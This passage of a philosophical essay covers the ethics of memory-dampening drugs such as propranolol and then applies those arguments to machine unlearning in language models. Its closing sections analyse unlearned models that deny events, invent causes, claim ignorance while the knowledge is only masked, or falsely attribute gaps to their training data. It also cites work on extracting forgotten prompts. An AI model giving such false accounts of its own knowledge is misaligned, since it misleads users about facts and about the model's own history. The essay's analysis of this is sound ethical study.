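The Council imagined a man who witnesses a shocking murder and immediately takes the beta blocker propranolol. Later he can recall it without pain, and might say, "Yes, I was there. But it wasn't so terrible." The feelings that come with a memory help people judge how bad an event was, so the man could have every fact right and still misunderstand what he saw. The Council had a similar worry about guilt. One member, Paul McHugh, asked whether anyone would want to give beta blockers to soldiers whose actions had killed children, so that they could do it again.

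Kolber replied that much of what makes a trauma bad is the suffering it causes survivors afterwards. A drug that prevents this suffering makes the event less terrible, and doesn't just make it seem so. Doctors also treat soldiers' physical wounds, even if this makes war seem less horrible. If a witness sounds unusually calm in court, an expert can explain why to the jury.

The point about suffering is convincing for victims but much less so for the man in the Council's example. A murder is bad mainly because of what happens to the person killed, and a bystander's peace of mind doesn't change that. Kolber accepted that researchers may need to check whether a drug weakens remorse.

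Elsey and Kindt (2016), in *Manipulating Human Memory Through Reconsolidation*, add that strong emotion is a poor guide to wrongdoing. A hostage taker has done wrong whether or not the hostage is traumatised, and people with PTSD often blame themselves for attacks they suffered. They also note that people can learn new fears after the treatment, so it doesn't numb them to later events. These are good reasons to treat victims, but they don't settle whether to treat perpetrators, whose guilt may be fully justified. The relearning experiments also tested fear, not remorse.

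The Council also doubted that anyone could give proper consent in the hours after a trauma, before knowing what the memory would come to mean. Kolber answered that injured patients consent to amputations in the same state of shock, and that some women at high genetic risk of breast cancer choose preventive surgery although many would never have developed the disease. Treatment at the time of recall largely avoids the problem, because doctors can wait until a patient has had time to recover without help and still has PTSD.

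### The planet Dearth

A more general objection was that people should respect what nature has given them, including their ways of coping with trauma. Kolber tested this with an imaginary world called Dearth, whose inhabitants resemble us but suffer less from traumatic memories. They invent a drug that would make their memories as vivid and persistent as ours. Few people would force them to take it. Kolber argues that if they may refuse the drug to avoid painful memories, we should be free to take a drug that lets us avoid the same memories.

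The Council might answer that humans should cope in human ways. Kolber responds that humans differ so much that some of us already live as if on Dearth, while others, even in the same family, are prone to PTSD. We therefore can't infer from human nature how much anyone ought to suffer.

This is a strong argument against preferring a response just because it is natural. It doesn't show that we would be better off without every painful response, which is the issue that *authenticity*, or being true to oneself, raises.

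### Authenticity

Erler (2010), in *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?*, considers several people who alter their memories. An "amnesiac" Lady Macbeth erases her memory of King Duncan's murder, which she urged her husband to commit. A "carefree" Lady Macbeth remembers the murder but no longer feels guilty. Carl, an abused man who became a violent criminal, gets parole in exchange for letting doctors erase and replace his memories of the abuse and of his worst crimes. Elisabeth was bullied at school and avoids her old classmates, who have never apologised. She dulls the memories, stops resenting her classmates and becomes happier.

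Erler compares three accounts of authenticity. On the first, which philosophers often attribute to Harry Frankfurt, people are authentic when they act on desires they fully endorse. The second, an existentialist account, requires their choices to be honest and autonomous. On Erler's own account, people are inauthentic if they fail to stay true to their actual dispositions when staying true to them would have been valuable. The table shows whether each account counts the person's later life as inauthentic.

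| Person | Full endorsement | Existentialist | Erler's account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amnesiac Lady Macbeth | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carefree Lady Macbeth | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Carl | No | Yes | Yes |
| Elisabeth | No | No | Yes |

Erler's account is the only one on which Elisabeth is in any way inauthentic. She remembers what happened, so she is not deceiving herself, and she endorses her choice. Erler objects that resentment was a reasonable response to cruelty and was her own. Her friend Sonya suffered similar bullying and shrugged it off, which was also reasonable for someone of Sonya's temperament. Elisabeth gave up her own reasonable response for another that didn't come from her character.

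Sonya is much like an inhabitant of Dearth, and Kolber could ask why Elisabeth's temperament deserves protection if Sonya's is just as good. I doubt Erler has a decisive answer, and he allows that Elisabeth's well-being might outweigh her authenticity. His argument is stronger for the carefree Lady Macbeth, because guilt, unlike indifference, is a fitting response to her crime. Erler notes that a natural killer who never felt guilty would be callous but not inauthentic. Lady Macbeth is inauthentic because she would have felt the guilt if she had not removed it.

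Some critics doubt that people have a stable self to be true to. *Erasing traumatic memories* cites cognitive science research that may undermine the idea of a firm core to the person. Erler's account is compatible with this research, because by "true self" he means only the set of traits that most shape someone's life at the time, and that set can change.

Other writers focus on a person's life story. According to *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, people who lose an important memory may no longer understand how they ended up where they are. Zawadzki (2023), in *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, warns that a decision about modifying memory that ignores a person's social life could leave them unable to build and maintain an identity of their own. That seems plausible for a shared memory. If a widow erased her memory of a painful holiday, her children would still remember it and talk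 about it.

### The duty to remember

The Council suggested that people who witness atrocities may have a duty to remember them. It gave the example of Holocaust survivors, and wrote that using drugs to dull their memories on a large scale would be a loss to everyone. But it also wrote that nobody should force survivors to endure such memories for the benefit of others.

Kolber distinguishes two reasons for keeping a memory. One is to honour the dead. He argues that remembering honours them only if it is a choice, so a drug that makes forgetting possible could give remembering more meaning. The other reason is that someone needs the information. If a bystander is the only person who saw a serial rapist's face, nearly everyone would agree that they should keep the memory until it has helped convict the rapist. We might expect even the victim to wait an hour for a police artist before taking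 the drug, but it's much less clear that she should wait so long that the drug no longer works.

American law already covers some of these cases. In 1892 a court in Maine held that getting a witness drunk to keep him from testifying was obstruction of justice. Kolber thinks the same reasoning could apply to a rapist who uses a drug to impair his victim's memory. More troublingly, it might apply to a robbery victim who takes the drug only for relief, because some courts convict people who merely knew, or should have foreseen, that they would impede a case. He doubts that prosecutors would bring such a charge.

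The law could also pressure people to forget. Courts can reduce an injured person's compensation for harm that reasonable treatment would have prevented, and they have mostly applied this rule even to people who refused surgery on religious grounds. A crash victim who refused a memory drug might therefore receive less money. Elsey and Kindt foresee similar pressure in sport and music, where a performer might feel obliged to have a fear removed to avoid letting the team down.

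Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, take a position close to Kolber's. They would leave the choice to individuals, as long as those individuals don't harm themselves or others in certain ways and have no duty to keep the memory. I think this is right as a default for people, but it leaves the hardest question, when someone has such a duty, to be settled case by case.

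### What propranolol does to these arguments

Many of these objections are about forgetting facts, but people who take propranolol generally still remember them. Elsey and Kindt report that people treated for spider phobia still remembered having been afraid. They argue that the treatment might even help people with PTSD make sense of their lives, since excessive fear can make a trauma hard to recall deliberately. They also consider misleading questions from police and lawyers a greater threat to testimony than propranolol.

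On this evidence, the amnesiac Lady Macbeth is a poor guide to propranolol's effects, while the carefree Lady Macbeth and Elisabeth are closer examples. *Memory-Modulation* retells Elisabeth's story with propranolol as the drug. But propranolol's best-supported effect is on a blink response, so it is far from clear whether the drug can remove guilt or resentment.

In his 2025 essay *Emotion and memory can't be safely separated*, Wilkinson challenges the assumption that a drug can remove only the emotion from a memory. He works in newborn intensive care and wrote the essay partly with bereaved parents in mind. He warns that emotion and memory are so closely linked that numbing one could alter the other and change a person's identity. He also wants limits on treating emotional pain as a medical problem. His example is a woman who, more than a year after discovering her husband's infidelity,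 described her pain as a monster clawing out her heart. After three sessions of recall with propranolol, the pain had faded into the background.

Wilkinson accepts that the treatment doesn't erase memories. It is still unclear whether it changes them in subtler ways. Elsey and Kindt acknowledge that the early PTSD studies did not explicitly test memory for facts. The French team later found no difference between propranolol and placebo on a questionnaire, which is evidence against a large change but doesn't rule out a small one.

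His worry about medicalisation applies even when the patient forgets no facts. Grief for a dead child is a fitting response, and a parent might reasonably refuse to have it dulled. The betrayed woman is a harder case, because pain can begin as a fitting response and continue long after it has stopped doing her any good. No medical test can identify that point, so her own judgement should count for a great deal.

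Researchers at Tohoku University in Japan have worked on selectively deleting traumatic memories in mice. Burkett (2025), in *Memory Erasure and Forgetting Who You Are*, responds to this work and asks whether people could have a moral reason to keep even very bad memories. If such a method ever worked in humans, the arguments about lost facts would fully apply.

### Living truthfully after erasure

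Erler (2022), in *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness*, examines those arguments by separating two kinds of truthfulness: having accurate beliefs about your own life and presenting yourself accurately to other people. Erasing a memory can damage both. For example, someone who has erased her memory of a fraud conviction may sincerely tell a new business partner that she has never been in trouble, leaving the partner as badly informed as if she had lied.

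Erasing a memory can remove true information even if the memory is partly wrong. A person may forget who told them about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster but correctly remember that the shuttle exploded, and erasure would remove that too. This counts against the common reply that memories are so unreliable that erasing one loses little truth. In a well-known study, the accuracy of people's recall of how they had heard about the disaster averaged 2.95 out of 7, or about 42 percent, after two and a half years. That score doesn't mean that most of the memories were entirely false. Erler also points out that a study of memories of the September 11 attacks found about 70 percent accuracy after three years.

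Erler agrees with critics that other values can outweigh truthfulness, even when nobody is ill. He discusses a young scientist haunted by a humiliating conference talk. Keeping the memory might drive him to do better work, but it would be harsh to say that he must keep it. Erler also reports Liao and Sandberg's suggestion that erasing a criminal's memory of a crime might make him less likely to repeat it, since having done something once can make it easier to do again. One could equally argue that erasing the memory removes the guilt that might have deterred him.

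In another of Erler's examples, Susan misleads others without lying. She takes medication to control her nerves when she speaks in public, and her audience assumes that she is naturally confident. She does nothing wrong by failing to correct them, at least if nobody asks. People usually do ask about language models, so a developer can rarely use Susan's excuse.

### Which arguments need someone with interests

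People dispute whether language models have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for the model itself. Some of the arguments about altering memory apply only if models have interests. Others depend only on the people who use a model or are affected by it.

| Argument | What it presupposes | How it applies to unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relief from suffering | Someone who suffers | To people whose private lives the model exposes; to the model only if it can suffer |
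| Consent | Someone whose own choice counts | To the model only if it has interests |
| Authenticity | Someone for whom being true to oneself is valuable | To the model only if it has interests |
| Truth | Someone who relies on an answer | Fully |
| Accountability | Someone responsible for what happened | To the developer |
| Harm to third parties | People who could be harmed | Fully |

The main argument for treating Rita Magil is that treatment would bring her relief. Developers, however, usually make a model unlearn something for the sake of other people, such as a woman whose medical records appear in the training data. She has an interest in the model forgetting them, whatever kind of thing the model is. Kolber's "freedom of memory" is a set of rights over one's own mind, so it gives developers no special licence to alter a model. It also doesn't protect the model unless the model has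 a mind in the relevant sense.

Developers can train a model to agree to unlearning or to object to it, so its consent or objection alone is weak evidence of what is good for it. If models do have interests, developers would need some other way to find out what those interests are.

The argument from authenticity is easier to misapply to models. A persona seems to fit Erler's description of a true self, but a stable pattern of behaviour doesn't show that staying true to those dispositions is valuable in itself, which his account also requires. Preventing harm may still give users good reason to want a persona to stay the same, even if the model has no true self. For example, someone who relies on a model's caution about medicines could be harmed if unlearning removed it without warning.

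The Council's worry about blunted feeling may also apply only in part to models. A model may have no feelings to blunt, but it can still describe a massacre as a minor incident, which would mislead its readers in the same way that the Council's calm witness would mislead listeners.

The argument from accountability applies most directly to models. The Council wrote that Lady Macbeth, cured of her guilt, "would remain the murderess she was". Likewise, a developer that trains a model on pirated books has still done so after making the model unlearn them. Unlearning may stop further harm, but it doesn't compensate anyone for the earlier use.

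Unlearning can also destroy evidence. If authors sue a developer because its model recites their novels, the developer could make the model unlearn the novels before the court's experts can test it. This resembles the obstruction cases, except that a developer can keep a copy of the original weights for the court, whereas a witness can't copy a memory. When the removal is meant to protect someone's privacy, keeping a copy is a problem because the private information still exists. Kolber's example of a victim who waits an hour for the police artist suggests that a reasonable compromise is to keep the copy under restricted access, record what the court needs and then delete it.

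### A model that has unlearned an event

Imagine that an explosion at a chemical plant killed several workers, and that the press published some of the victims' medical details. To protect the families, a developer makes its model unlearn everything about the explosion. Years later, the daughter of one of the workers asks the model what caused it. The model might respond in one of five ways:

- It denies that there was an explosion.
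- It invents a cause, such as a careless worker.
- It answers that it doesn't know.
- It answers that its training data did not cover the event.
- It answers that its developer removed the information.

A false denial may persuade someone to stop looking, while an invented cause may lead them to blame an innocent person. Gu and colleagues consider invented substitutes dishonest, including those produced by Eldan and Russinovich's method, because they mislead users more than admitting uncertainty would. Erler similarly argues that erasing a person's memories raises greater concerns about truthfulness when it comes with false memories.

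A model's "I don't know" is true only if the knowledge is gone. Gu and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse questions on a removed subject often refused them but still chose many correct answers on a multiple-choice test. They call this masked knowledge. If the daughter's model has only learned to refuse, the "I don't know" it gives her is false, because it still has the knowledge.

Gu and colleagues also check whether a model keeps to its answer:

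share refused twice = share refused at first × share of those refused again

A model that declines 80 percent of questions, but gives way on half of them when the user asks again, scores only 40 percent.

The fourth answer may be the most common. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) classifies the ways models disclaim knowledge and finds that unlearned models most often attribute the gap to their training data or scope. "My training data did not cover this" would be true for a model that never trained on reports of the explosion, but it is false for the unlearned model, because its data did cover the event and the developer removed what it had learned.

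The strict standard for unlearning can conflict with honesty. It requires an unlearned model to give the same answer as one that never saw the data, even when that answer is a false account of the model's own history. A model that correctly reported the removal would fail the standard. I think developers should accept that departure from the standard for the sake of honesty, or record the removal somewhere other than the weights.

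The fifth answer is true and tells the daughter to look elsewhere. But a model that has completely forgotten the explosion can't recognise that her question is about it. The developer would need a separate filter that compares questions with a list of removed subjects. For a public event, the developer could publish the list.

For a private person, the same answer would reveal that someone had asked for the removal, which that person might have wanted to hide. Silence offers limited protection, since *Extracting Forgotten Prompts* shows that outsiders can sometimes reconstruct the subject of forgotten prompts from the altered model. In such cases a developer could add the same notice to every "I don't know", whether or not the subject was removed. It would explain that some information has been taken out of the model, so a missing answer doesn't mean that nothing happened. The notice wouldn't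 tell the daughter what caused the explosion, but it would give her a reason to check a newspaper archive.
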